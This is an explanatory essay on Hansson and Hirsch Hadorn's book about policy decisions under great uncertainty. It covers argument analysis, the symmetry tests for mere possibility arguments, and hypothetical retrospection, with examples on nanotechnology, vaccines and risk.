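# Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn's "The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis"

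## What problem does the book address, and why does it turn to arguments?

*The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis: Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Springer, 2016) is a collection of fourteen essays by philosophers on how to make policy decisions when important facts or values are unknown. Its editors are Sven Ove Hansson and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn. Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has worked on topics from logic to the ethics of risk. Hirsch Hadorn, of ETH Zurich, has worked on environmental ethics and the philosophy of sustainability research.

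The book addresses the problem that governments often have to act before scientists can tell them how likely the various results are. In *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn mention long-term projections of extreme weather in particular regions. These projections lack probabilities, but decision-makers may have good reason to act anyway and still need advice. Standard methods such as cost-benefit analysis depend on probabilities. The editors propose to work instead with the reasons people give for and against each option, and to check whether the conclusions follow.

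The editors wrote the two introductory chapters, and seven chapters on methods follow. Georg Brun and Gregor Betz explain how to analyse arguments, Hansson how to evaluate uncertainties, Betz how to reason from possibilities, and Hirsch Hadorn how to choose the timing of a decision. Niklas Möller discusses decisions in which the values are uncertain. Karin Edvardsson Björnberg writes on setting and revising goals. She argued earlier, in *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (2009), that a system of goals must be at least somewhat coherent to be rational. Till Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016) examines how the description of a decision problem affects what people choose.

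The rest of the book consists of five case studies, on flood protection, the 2008 financial crisis, nuclear waste, synthetic biology and climate geoengineering (deliberate technical interference with the climate). These draw on the methods chapters. For example, Doorn (2016), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty in Flood Risk Governance*, applies strategies for framing, timing, goal setting and uncertain values to floods.

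### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that may happen, but decision theorists use the word more narrowly. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022), Hansson explains that a decision is "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available. It is "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available, as when a forecaster can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4.

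Strictly speaking, almost nothing outside a textbook counts as risk in this sense. The clear cases involve dice or coins that everyone knows to be fair. An engineer with long records of how often a certain valve fails can reasonably treat the failure rate as known. An expert's guess at the failure rate of a new type of valve has much less evidence behind it, although a report may list both figures in the same column. So when analysts treat a real decision as one under risk, they have chosen to simplify it. Hansson thinks this is often useful, provided they remember that it is a simplification.

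The book's main subject is a third situation, which the editors call great uncertainty, in which more than the probabilities is missing. (Some authors call it deep uncertainty. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, uses that term more narrowly, for cases in which nobody can predict the outcomes probabilistically.) Hansson had already sorted the gaps in a 1996 paper, "Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty":

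- The options may be unknown. The list may be unfinished, or people may disagree about which problem the decision should solve. A decision about nuclear waste may concern only the waste that already exists, or also the waste that future reactors would produce.
- The consequences of some or all options may be unknown.
- It may be unclear whom to believe, because recognised experts disagree or because nobody agrees on who the experts are.
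- The values may be unsettled. If a decision affects people a century from now, it is hard to say what they will care about, and whether their values or ours should count.

### What expected value needs

The usual rule for decisions under risk is to compare expected values. For each option, the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the managers of a factory must choose between two coolants and want as few injuries as possible. Coolant A has a 1 in 100 chance of a leak that would injure 50 people, and coolant B has a 1 in 10 chance of a leak that would injure 2.

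- Coolant A: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 expected injuries
- Coolant B: 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 expected injuries

Coolant B comes out ahead. To reach this result, the managers needed a list of options, the possible outcomes of each option, a probability for each outcome and a number for how bad it would be. Choosing that last number involves a moral judgement, since a plain count of injuries gives the same weight to a worker who accepted the danger and a neighbour who did not.

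Suppose that coolant B can also break down into a gas that would injure 1,000 people, and that no one has thought of this. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 expected injury. The total for B rises to 1.2, and A is the better choice. Even a chance of 3 in 10,000 would make the two totals equal. Leaving the gas off the list has the same effect on the sum as giving it a probability of zero, so the managers cannot tell from the arithmetic that something is wrong.

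In *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis*, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn consider a real proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles through the stratosphere. Even after a thorough study, doubt would remain about whether all the dangers had been found, but conventional risk analysis starts from the assumption that they have been.

### The casino and the jungle

In *From the casino to the jungle*, Hansson (2009) argues that life is usually more like an unexplored jungle than a casino. A gambler at a roulette table comes about as close as anyone does to knowing the odds, whereas a traveller about to enter the jungle does not know them and may not even know what dangers to fear. Hansson argues that the disciplines that advise decision-makers nevertheless commonly proceed as if they had reasonably reliable probabilities for every possible outcome. He calls this mistake the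 tuxedo fallacy, because the adviser is figuratively dressed for the casino while in the jungle.

The mistake can occur in quite careful work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these figures gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, provided that the valves fail independently. However, one fire, or one error repeated in maintenance, could disable all three.

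Engineers have long protected people without relying on such figures. They build a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect, or they put several barriers in a row in case one fails. Hansson concludes that these methods handle uncertainty better than probabilistic risk analysis does, though he wants to keep that analysis as one tool among others. The comparison seems fair for dangers that nobody foresaw, but it has limits. A bridge with three times the necessary strength is safe against an unexpectedly heavy lorry, but it is much less clearly safe against a failure that has nothing to do with load.

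### Can probability represent all uncertainty?

Some people think probabilities can be used even when uncertainty is very great. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley wrote in 2004, in a passage that Betz quotes, that probability is in principle "uniquely appropriate for the representation and quantification of all forms of uncertainty". Betz calls this position probabilism. On this view a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so a person can have one for any event, however little evidence there is. O'Hagan and Oakley thought these probabilities were hard to find out, and titled their paper "Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly".

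One difficulty is assigning probabilities when there are no data. Some authors recommend giving every possibility the same probability, but the result then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Grüne-Yanoff points out that tomorrow's weather can be divided into "sunshine" and "no sunshine", or into "sunshine", "clouds", "rain" and "snow". Sunshine gets a probability of 1/2 under the first division and 1/4 under the second, without any new information about the weather. Betz reports that most Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, seem to concede that all starting probabilities involve subjective judgement, though the idea of objective starting probabilities still has defenders.

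Betz also counts a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 as an important argument against probabilism. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than black and the second requires the reverse. A probabilist can answer that such people are irrational, but whether they are is the point in dispute, so the puzzle alone does not settle the matter.

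As a middle way, an analyst can replace the single number with a range or attach second-order probabilities, which measure how likely each candidate probability is to be the right one. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn (2016), in *Introducing the Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis*, grant that some of these methods represent incomplete knowledge better than single probabilities do. But they point out that the richer measures still leave out uncertainty about values, about where the decision begins and ends, and about how it relates to other decisions. They add that the further a measure departs from ordinary probabilities, the harder it is to use in a rule that gives a definite answer.

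The coolants illustrate the second point. Suppose the managers have now heard of the gas but can say only that its probability is between zero and 1 in 1,000. The expected injuries from coolant B are then between 0.2 and 1.2. Coolant A's 0.5 falls within that range, so the managers can't choose by the rule "choose the lower figure". They need a further rule, perhaps one based on the worst end of the range, and a reason for adopting it.

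The first reply is more open to challenge, because a probabilist could treat doubt about values as another uncertainty and assign probabilities to rival moral views. That would not help much with an incomplete list of options, though, since it would not identify the missing ones. Someone could also accept both O'Hagan and Oakley's claim, which is about what probability can represent in principle, and the editors' claim, which is mostly about what an adviser can do with the information at hand.

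### How argument analysis works

Brun and Betz, in *Analysing practical argumentation*, describe the alternative in detail. The analyst starts from what people have said or written in a debate and reconstructs each argument as a list of premises with a conclusion. The analyst then evaluates whether the premises are acceptable and whether they support the conclusion. In practice, the analyst goes back and forth between reconstruction and evaluation.

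Most arguments leave out premises that the speaker takes to be obvious, and the analyst has to supply them. The principle of accuracy requires the analyst to stay close to the text and its context, while the principle of charity requires giving the argument a good chance of succeeding. These principles can conflict, and there is no formal procedure for choosing between them.

The conclusion of a policy argument states what someone should do, and purely factual premises cannot establish that. At least one premise has to be normative, meaning that it states what is required, permitted or forbidden. Speakers often leave this premise unsaid.

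Brun and Betz take an example from a handbook for debaters, published in 1999. The world faces an energy crisis, the argument runs: oil will be gone within fifty years and coal sooner, and it is hard to see how alternative sources could meet growing needs. (They note that many of the handbook's factual claims are false.) The handbook lists this as a reason for expanding nuclear power. In slightly simplified form, their reconstruction is:

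1. If nuclear power does not expand and growing energy needs are still met, then either fossil fuels or alternative sources will meet them.
2. Fossil fuels cannot meet them, because supplies are limited.
3. Alternative sources cannot meet them.
4. So either nuclear power expands or growing needs will go unmet.
5. Growing energy needs must be met.
6. If an end is required, then so is whatever is necessary to reach it.
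7. So the world should expand its use of nuclear power.

The handbook's version is only about oil, coal and wind farms. It leaves out premise 5, without which the conclusion does not follow. Stating that premise lets people disagree with it. An engineer who believes in solar power will reject premise 3. Someone who thinks rich countries should use less energy may accept every factual claim and still reject premise 5, so more data on coal reserves won't change that person's mind.

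The same handbook has an argument against nuclear power on the grounds that power stations are time-bombs that leave a radioactive legacy. Brun and Betz supply the premise that nobody should carry out a measure that poses severe environmental and health risks to present and future generations. Both reconstructed arguments are valid, but their conclusions contradict each other, so no one can consistently accept all the premises of both. A list of pros and cons would not reveal this, and Brun and Betz think it would be irrational to settle the question by counting the entries.

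This gives the analyst a set of if-then statements. Whether the premises are true remains a question for science or ethics, and a different analyst may defend a different reconstruction. This is a limitation for anyone who hoped for a verdict. But the method applies where expected value does not, and it can also be used to examine expected value calculations. The calculation about the coolants is an argument whose premises are that the list of outcomes is complete, that the probabilities are right, and that one ought to choose the option with the fewest expected injuries. Brun and Betz therefore regard argument analysis as the more general method, and traditional decision theory as the part of it that deals with arguments from consequences when the necessary information exists.

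Grüne-Yanoff gives another reason for not leaving decisions to a fixed procedure. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72 percent chose the certain option. The researchers then described the same options to another 155 people in terms of deaths: either 400 would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

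The expected number of survivors is 200 in all four descriptions, and only people's choices changed, so the experiment could also be read as a case for relying on calculation. It is a more serious problem when analysts base their values on people's preferences. If those preferences reverse with the wording, someone has to decide which wording to trust, and Grüne-Yanoff thinks the descriptions should be compared through argument.

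### An older argumentative turn

The phrase "argumentative turn" was more than twenty years old when the book appeared. Fischer and Forester's collection *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis and Planning* (1993) brought together political scientists and planners who studied the role of language and persuasion in policymaking. Maarten Hajer wrote about the coalitions that formed around acid rain in Britain, and James Throgmorton wrote about surveys as a rhetorical device in planning Chicago's electricity supply. Gottweis and Fischer, in *The Argumentative Turn Revisited*, describe the collection as a move away from the empirical and analytic approach that dominated the field.

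Contributors to the 1993 book emphasised that policy arguments are always selective and that relations of power shape them, while Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn's contributors want to know whether an argument is good. Brun and Betz present the 2016 book as both a normative contribution to the older programme and an extension of it, since political science and the empirical study of discourse had dominated that programme. The older work remains a useful caution, because a bad argument can still prevail over a sound one if more powerful people back it. The editors say that democratic legitimacy needs a social framework that gives rational argument a large role, and argument analysis cannot create that framework on its own.

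### Three groups of tools

*Argument-based decision support for risk analysis* (Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn 2018), published two years after the book, sorts the tools into three groups. The first group helps people structure a decision by showing what difference it makes to draw its boundaries one way or another, and by helping them choose between the versions. The book's chapters on framing, goals and timing fit in this group. The second group helps people evaluate the options. Hansson's tests for mere possibility arguments, which rest only on what an action could lead to, are a natural example. The third group helps people choose among the options by comparing the strength of the arguments for and against each. Hypothetical retrospection, in which one judges a decision from imagined future viewpoints, is relevant to that choice.

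The editors consider calculating expected values very useful, though "not a panacea". They say that arguments can partly replace quantitative analysis where information is too poor for that analysis to be reliable.

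## How does Hansson test an argument that something could happen?

Suppose a chemist warns the factory managers about the gas from coolant B, but has no idea how likely the gas is to form. The managers now have some reason to avoid coolant B, though it is not obvious how much weight that reason deserves. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument, which draws a conclusion from only the possibility that an action will have certain consequences.

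The paper is about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on a scale of billionths of a metre. Critics feared implants that control behaviour, or tiny machines that copy themselves and eventually replace the human race. Enthusiasts hoped for cheap solar energy and an end to major diseases. Nobody knew whether most of these things were possible. Hansson noticed that each side was well aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions but tended to play it down in its own.

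Mere possibility arguments have a negative and a positive form. In both, A is an action and B is something it might lead to.

- Negative: A can lead to B. B should not happen. So A should not happen.
- Positive: A can lead to B. B should happen. So A should happen.

If A is the development of nanotechnology, the argument is negative when B is a new means of mind control and positive when B is a device that clears blocked arteries.

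Neither conclusion follows from the premises alone. An analyst could make the negative form valid by adding the premise that nobody should do anything that can lead to a bad result, but that premise would rule out almost every action. A more sensible premise would have to separate the possibilities that matter from those that don't.

Hansson thinks a mere possibility can sometimes be decisive. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down.

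Someone could also argue against research on nanodevices that would carry a drug to the organ that needs it, because the devices could have severe toxic effects that doctors discover only after many years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive than the warning to the visitor, because the same devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. If the research stops, patients could lose much more than the moment's amusement the visitor gives up by heeding the warning.

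Sometimes evidence about probability can strengthen an argument that something could happen. In another of Hansson's examples, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill and replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The other speaker answers that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking, which is a much stronger argument because it is based on probability. Hansson concentrates on arguments that cannot be strengthened in this way, as he says is often the case with nanotechnology.

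### Too many possibilities

The main problem with mere possibility arguments is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of them. Causes combine so chaotically that almost any action could have extremely good or extremely bad consequences. In one of Hansson's examples, raising government officials' pensions leads through some unknown chain of events to a nuclear war, but not raising them could do the same. Hansson would leave such possibilities out of most deliberations unless there is some reason to find them more credible for one option than for another. He suggests checking whether a possibility is specific to a technology by asking whether the same argument would apply equally well to other technologies.

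Hansson warns against two fallacies. One is to consider only the possibilities that somebody has already raised. His *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* gives the example of polywater, a supposed form of water that caused a scare in 1969. A letter in *Nature* warned that it could grow at the expense of ordinary water until it replaced all the water on Earth and destroyed all life. Some people proposed precautions. Polywater was chemically very implausible, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist.

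Hansson sees no obvious reason to single out polywater from the many other implausible doomsday scenarios. He quotes Michael King and colleagues, who point out that any newly made chemical might conceivably start a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer. They think it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis for that reason, and Hansson adds that a ban would end the development of new medicines.

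The other fallacy is to pick out only the possibilities that support a view one already holds. Hansson thinks the danger is greatest when well-resourced or passionate groups are active on only one side of an issue, because people then get the impression that all the possibilities support the same conclusion. He also thinks fears are hard to dispel once they have spread. In July 1974 researchers voluntarily suspended some experiments with genetically modified DNA, and in February 1975 participants at a conference agreed that the dangers were manageable. According to Hansson, massive evidence has since confirmed that judgment, but some activists still describe the technology as largely unknown and potentially disastrous.

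### The test of alternative effects

Hansson's two symmetry tests are meant to counter both fallacies, because they require people to look for new possibilities that point the other way. The test of alternative effects is a search for an opposite effect of the same action. Against a negative argument, it works like this:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So A should not happen.
4. However, if A happens, B′ is no less plausible than B.
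5. It is at least as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B.
6. So A should happen.

Lines 1 to 3 are the original argument, and the reply begins at line 4. For a positive argument, B is something good and B′ is something at least as urgent to avoid, so the reply's conclusion is that A should not happen.

In one of Hansson's examples, opponents of nanotechnology argue that it could make insect-sized flying robots possible (A) and that armies could use them for attack (B). Hansson replies that states could equally well use them to gather intelligence (B′). This satisfies line 4, since nobody has shown that spying is a less plausible use than attack.

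Line 5 needs more support. Hansson assumes that countries are less likely to go to war if they have reliable intelligence about each other. He admits that this is controversial, but the original argument also depends on a controversial assumption, that more efficient weapons make wars more likely or more harmful.

The opponents can then revise their argument and say that terrorists could use the robots too. Hansson answers that robots used for intelligence could make it much harder for terrorists to hide. He leaves open whether some version of the military argument would survive the test. The exchange still makes some progress. It began with the claim that robots could be weapons and has led to the question of whether they would help attackers more than defenders, which military analysts can at least study.

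### The test of alternative causes

A possible effect may also be just as likely to occur without the action. The test of alternative causes looks for this. Against a negative argument, lines 1 to 3 are the same as before, and the reply continues:

4. However, B′ is no less plausible without A than B is with A.
5. It is at least as urgent to prevent B′ as to prevent B.
6. So A should happen.

B′ may be B itself, in which case line 5 is unnecessary. When the test is applied to a positive argument, B′ is a benefit that is at least as urgent as B and no less plausible without A. The editors use this test in *Introducing the Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* and refer readers to Hansson's chapter for it.

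If nobody has studied how either coolant breaks down, coolant A could produce a poisonous gas too, so the warning about coolant B gives no reason to prefer coolant A. But if the chemist can describe a reaction that needs an ingredient found only in coolant B, the warning passes the test.

Hansson applies the test to the "nano divide", the prediction that inequality will grow between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who do not. The world already has large divides in sanitation, food technology, medicine and computing. Any new technology that improves people's lives will probably follow the same pattern, including the technologies that would receive the money if nanotechnology did not. So Hansson doubts that the nano divide is a reason against nanotechnology in particular.

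The strength of Hansson's reply depends on what would happen without nanotechnology. The reply works well if the money would go to another advanced technology that rich countries would get first, but less well if it would pay for sanitation in poor countries, which might reduce inequality. Even if the reply succeeds, the divide could still be a good reason to spread the benefits of new technologies more evenly.

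Hansson's other example is a positive argument. Supporters of nanotechnology sometimes say it could provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater. But nobody knows which technology, if any, will do this, and it could just as well be biotechnology. Hansson thinks that without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would solve the problem, the hope of cheap desalination may support scientific and technological research in general, but not nanotechnology specifically.

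Hansson applies both tests to the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Andrew Wakefield made this claim in a 1998 article based on falsified data. Studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has described a plausible mechanism. Some campaigners retreat to the weaker claim that the vaccine might cause autism, since science cannot rule this out with absolute certainty. Hansson replies that, in the same sense, riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries might cause autism (an alternative cause), and the vaccine might protect against it (an alternative effect). There is no reason to believe either alternative, and Hansson concludes that people should disregard the supposed danger in all practical decisions.

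### How much do the tests prove?

Hansson concedes in a note that the conclusion in line 6 of both tests is stronger than the premises allow. If it is exactly as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B, the two possibilities cancel out. The argument against A then fails, but this does not show that A should happen. For example, if the benefits of spying with insect-sized robots matched the dangers of attack, nobody would yet have a reason to build the robots.

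Hansson developed the tests for cases without meaningful probabilities, but line 4 may seem to bring probabilities back in by comparing how plausible B and B′ are. He answers that line 4 holds if B′ is at least as plausible as B, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. In the second case, nobody has to rank them. Line 4 is meant to stop people from arguing from mere possibilities when there is evidence that one of them is more likely.

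This is a reasonable answer, as nobody has to produce a number. But people still have to judge whether the evidence favours one possibility, and the result depends heavily on that judgement. In the pistol example, a nervous guard might shoot the visitor after misreading his movement as he puts the pistol down. If this were no less plausible than the pistol being loaded, the warning would fail the test of alternative causes. So would nearly every other warning, because counter-possibilities are as easy to invent as possibilities. Most people would dismiss the guard because they know what happens when someone fires a loaded pistol at his own head, and they know of no similar connection between putting a pistol down and being shot. So the tests seem to work best where people have at least some rough knowledge of this kind, and they may have very little about a completely unfamiliar technology.

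Line 5 is a value judgement. Brain implants that could control people's behaviour could also help disabled people move and feel their bodies again, and Hansson suggests weighing one possibility against the other. Someone who thinks that preventing harm matters more than providing benefits may agree that the two possibilities are equally plausible and still reject line 5. The test would at least show that the disagreement is about values.

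Betz also thinks the tests have a limited role. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, he imagines someone who prefers one option because the alternative could lead to disaster, and an opponent who shows that the preferred option could lead to an equally bad one. Betz calls such arguments, which consider only some of the possible effects, "weak and preliminary", since more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. He suggests treating them as rough guides for building fuller arguments piece by piece. Hansson would probably not object much, because he describes the tests as only a beginning. He expects them to eliminate many untenable arguments so that people can examine the rest in more detail.

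### The five-step procedure

By 2011, Hansson had made the tests part of a longer procedure. He argued that risk analysis and technology assessment had failed to predict the effects of technological choices, and that analysts should give up trying to predict them. They should study alternative ways in which the future could develop, and assess the resulting mere possibility arguments in five steps:

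1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Use hypothetical retrospection to look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect.

The order makes sense because searching in several directions first makes it harder to consider only the possibilities that one side has raised. Evaluating those possibilities scientifically then keeps people from debating something like polywater after chemists have refuted it.

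The scientific step won't always give a clear answer. Betz distinguishes between showing that a possibility is consistent with what people know and showing that it is false. For many of the imagined nanodevices, nobody had done either. A warning may also be meant to prevent the research needed to test it. Hansson notes that if scientists had heeded the warning about polywater, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and people might still not know that polywater does not exist.

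### Signs of a serious possibility

The fourth step uses three signs of seriousness, which Hansson traces to his 1996 paper on great uncertainty.

Hansson asks whether the action is novel, because surprises come mainly from things nobody has tried before. Releasing a new substance into the stratosphere is novel in this sense, but raising pensions is not.

Evidence about novelty can answer a fear, as it did for the Large Hadron Collider, a huge machine that makes particles collide. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, which led to a lawsuit to stop its construction. Hansson says that a major reason for dismissing the fear was that particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly hit the Earth. His sources include a 2008 safety review by Ellis and colleagues, which Betz also cites. Collisions at these energies were therefore not new, even though the machine was.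 This reasoning holds only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in the respects that matter, which physicists have to establish.

**Effects without limits in space or time.** Even unforeseen harm is limited if an action can affect only one valley for one season, but not if the action releases emissions that spread around the world or pesticides so stable that they remain in the environment for a very long time.

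Ecosystems and the atmosphere are complex systems that have reached a kind of balance, which people may be unable to restore if their interference causes a major disturbance. Hansson says much the same about economies, and sees this as a reason to reform them gradually.

He has also listed a necessary but not sufficient condition, asymmetry, which requires the uncertainty to be greater for one option than for another. The pensions example fails this condition because a nuclear war could follow from either decision.

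These signs are useful even when nobody can describe the danger. Hansson imagines a proposal to introduce a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common earthworm and will displace it. Suppose biologists have ruled out every specific worry, such as extra erosion or greater susceptibility to disease. Hansson thinks it would still not be irrational to reject the earthworm because it might have harmful effects nobody has thought of. It is a new organism, it could spread widely, and it would alter an ecosystem.

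The scientists who built the first nuclear bomb worried that it might start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Their calculations convinced them that they could neglect this risk. But as Hansson points out, the calculations could not rule out some other catastrophe that nobody had imagined.

Hansson does not expect to find exact criteria for when such unknown dangers are negligible, and the signs can conflict. The drug-carrying nanodevices would be new and would interfere with the human body, a complex system in balance. However, their toxic effects would presumably be limited to the patients who received them, and doctors could stop using the devices. The unknown dangers therefore seem a good reason to test the devices carefully and watch patients for many years, but a fairly weak reason to stop the research.

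## How can one choose when probabilities are missing?

People may still face a hard choice after discarding the weaker possibilities. The drug-carrying nanodevices could save people whom existing treatments cannot help, or they could prove toxic after many years, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either. The last step of Hansson's five-step procedure is meant for this situation. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) advises decision-makers to imagine looking back on each option from several possible futures, and to choose an option they could defend in all of them.

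The method extends an ordinary way of thinking. People tempted to drink too much in the evening sometimes stop because they think about the next morning. They can foresee that morning fairly well, so they have only one future to consider. But after a decision about nanodevices, events could take many courses, which Hansson calls branches. He wants the decision to withstand criticism whichever branch occurs.

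He argues that decisions based on expected value often fail in this respect. After an accident, companies rarely say that it was an acceptable part of a policy that maximised total benefits. They usually admit they should have done more, or blame someone else. This suggests that many people don't accept the calculation as a full justification. It is not a decisive objection to expected value, however, since companies may avoid that defence only because it would sound heartless.

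### How hypothetical retrospection works

The method has four steps:

1. For each option, look for the branches in which it would be hardest to defend having chosen it.
2. Pick a point in time in each of these branches from which to look back.
3. Judge the decision from there, using present moral values and the information available at the time of the decision.
4. Choose an option that is morally acceptable from every one of its viewpoints.

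An option can be acceptable without being the best, so several may pass.

Step 3 makes the method different from avoiding regret. Suppose someone declines to invest in a risky company, which then makes its shareholders rich. That person may regret the decision and still think it was right, given what they knew at the time. Hansson concludes that predicted regret is a poor guide.

His main example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that will be used only temporarily. No fire breaks out before the building closes, but the owner can still defend buying the alarm because there could have been a fire in which it saved lives.

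Now suppose there is a fire, and the owner regrets not installing a much more expensive but highly efficient sprinkler system. The owner may still think the decision was correct, because a fire was much less likely than no fire, and the cost of the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. In any branch, the owner can defend the decision by citing what might have happened in the others.

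The judgement covers the whole course of events, including how people reached the final result, and relies on the decision-maker's current values. Hansson sees no reason to apply moral values that people expect to acquire but do not yet endorse. He thinks it is often reasonable to allow for future changes in personal preferences, though he admits the line between preferences and moral values is not always clear.

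One should also compare the options from a future point when the same kind of information is available about each. Hansson imagines a choice between 10,000 euros in a month and a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning 30,000 euros in a year. Looking back after one month would be misleading because the lottery would still be undecided, so one should imagine looking back after a year.

### When no option is fully acceptable

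Sometimes each option would be unacceptable in at least one possible future. For example, measures that would satisfy everyone if a very improbable accident happened might be far too expensive in the more likely futures where it doesn't. Hansson compares such cases to moral dilemmas and recommends choosing the option that comes closest to being acceptable in every possible future.

He states the rule with a formula. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, with 0 meaning no violation. Choose an option a such that, for every option a′:

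max_v f(a, v) ≤ max_v f(a′, v)

In other words, find the highest score for each option, and choose the option whose highest score is lowest.

This nanodevice example and its scores are invented. The devices are safe and effective in the good branch and toxic in the bad one.

| Option | Good branch | Bad branch | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Staged trial | 2 | 4 | 4 |
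| Abandon | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Deploying the devices now gets a 9 in the bad branch because doctors would have exposed many patients to a danger they had hardly studied. Abandoning them gets a 6 in the good branch because patients would have died for lack of a treatment that nobody tried to develop. A staged trial would delay the treatment in the good branch and harm some volunteers in the bad one. The trial comes out best because its highest score is 4, lower than that of either alternative.

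Suppose new evidence then shows that the bad branch is very unlikely. Deploying the devices would be easier to defend even if they turned out to be toxic, so deployment's score in that branch might fall from 9 to 1. Deployment would then win, because its highest score would be 1. The evidence might also lower the trial's score in the bad branch, but the trial would still score 2 in the good branch because of the delay.

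This is how the rule differs from standard maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Mass poisoning is just as bad when it is unlikely, so the new evidence would not change the maximin choice unless it ruled the poisoning out. Hansson's scores are supposed to reflect any available information about probability.

Brun and Betz reconstruct a well-known objection to maximin that the economist John Harsanyi raised in 1975. Someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago. Getting to Chicago requires a flight, and the plane could crash. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job, so maximin favours New York, which Harsanyi thought highly irrational. Under Hansson's rule, the traveller could defend taking the flight even from the perspective of the branch where the plane crashes, because crashes are so rare.

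That defence depends on having some information about how likely a crash is. If nobody has any idea how likely the toxic effects are, there is no basis for lowering the 9, and Hansson's rule is much closer to worst-case reasoning.

### Does looking back add anything?

Hansson considers the objection that his method adds nothing important to moral reasoning, because the imagined judgement uses only knowledge and values that people already have. They could presumably judge the options directly. He replies that hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, which can change its result. Many severe accidents have followed from careless acts that were plainly indefensible afterwards. He offers risk managers a simplified version: "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens".

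The objection can be taken further, because it is not obvious why deployment should get a 0 from one viewpoint and a 9 from another if people use the same information and values at both. A perfect reasoner might give it the same score from each, which would make it pointless to search for the worst viewpoint. Hansson's reply is more convincing for ordinary people, who overlook things. He notes that an accident gives people reason to reconsider whether they were justified in thinking it improbable. Imagining the accident beforehand could lead them to check that estimate while they can still act on it.

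Imagination can also mislead people. A vivid picture of poisoned patients may make a remote danger seem greater than it is, while patients who die because a treatment does not exist are harder to picture. Looking for the least defensible branch of every option, including doing nothing, should reduce this problem but probably won't remove it.

Hansson also hoped the method might help people agree. He says that after an accident, people disagree mostly about who should have acted, and much less about what should have been done. He acknowledged in 2007 that there were no data from use of the method to show whether imagined accidents have the same effect.

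### Where do the scores come from?

Hansson calls his formula "somewhat overexact", and he doesn't explain how to measure a moral violation. The rule doesn't need exact scores, because only their order matters. The trial would still rank first if every 9 in the table became 900. But someone still has to decide whether exposing patients to a poorly studied danger is worse than denying them a possible cure, which is much of what the original disagreement was about.

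People can sometimes compare options without scoring how much each is worth. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from Hansson in which someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss can still defend having taken such a good chance, while someone who took the apple gave up that chance for very little.

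For harder cases, Hansson describes several kinds of argument people can use when they look back. One is that uncertainty tends to widen the range of permissible choices. Suppose an expert committee estimates that one drug has a 70 percent chance of curing a patient and another 80 percent. The physician arguably has a duty to prescribe the second drug if the estimates are well founded, but has more freedom to choose if they are shaky.

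Expected values can also matter, especially when events are numerous. Suppose a country expects 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without. Hansson regards this difference as a strong argument for making seat belts compulsory if the government wants to reduce deaths. With so many accidents, chance variations largely even out. He does not think the same argument works for a unique or very rare event.

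It also matters who bears the risk. Hansson proposes that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risks by others, though stronger reasons can override it. He considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive. By this standard, giving nanodevices to patients who may benefit from them is easier to defend than releasing the devices where they could harm people who gain nothing.

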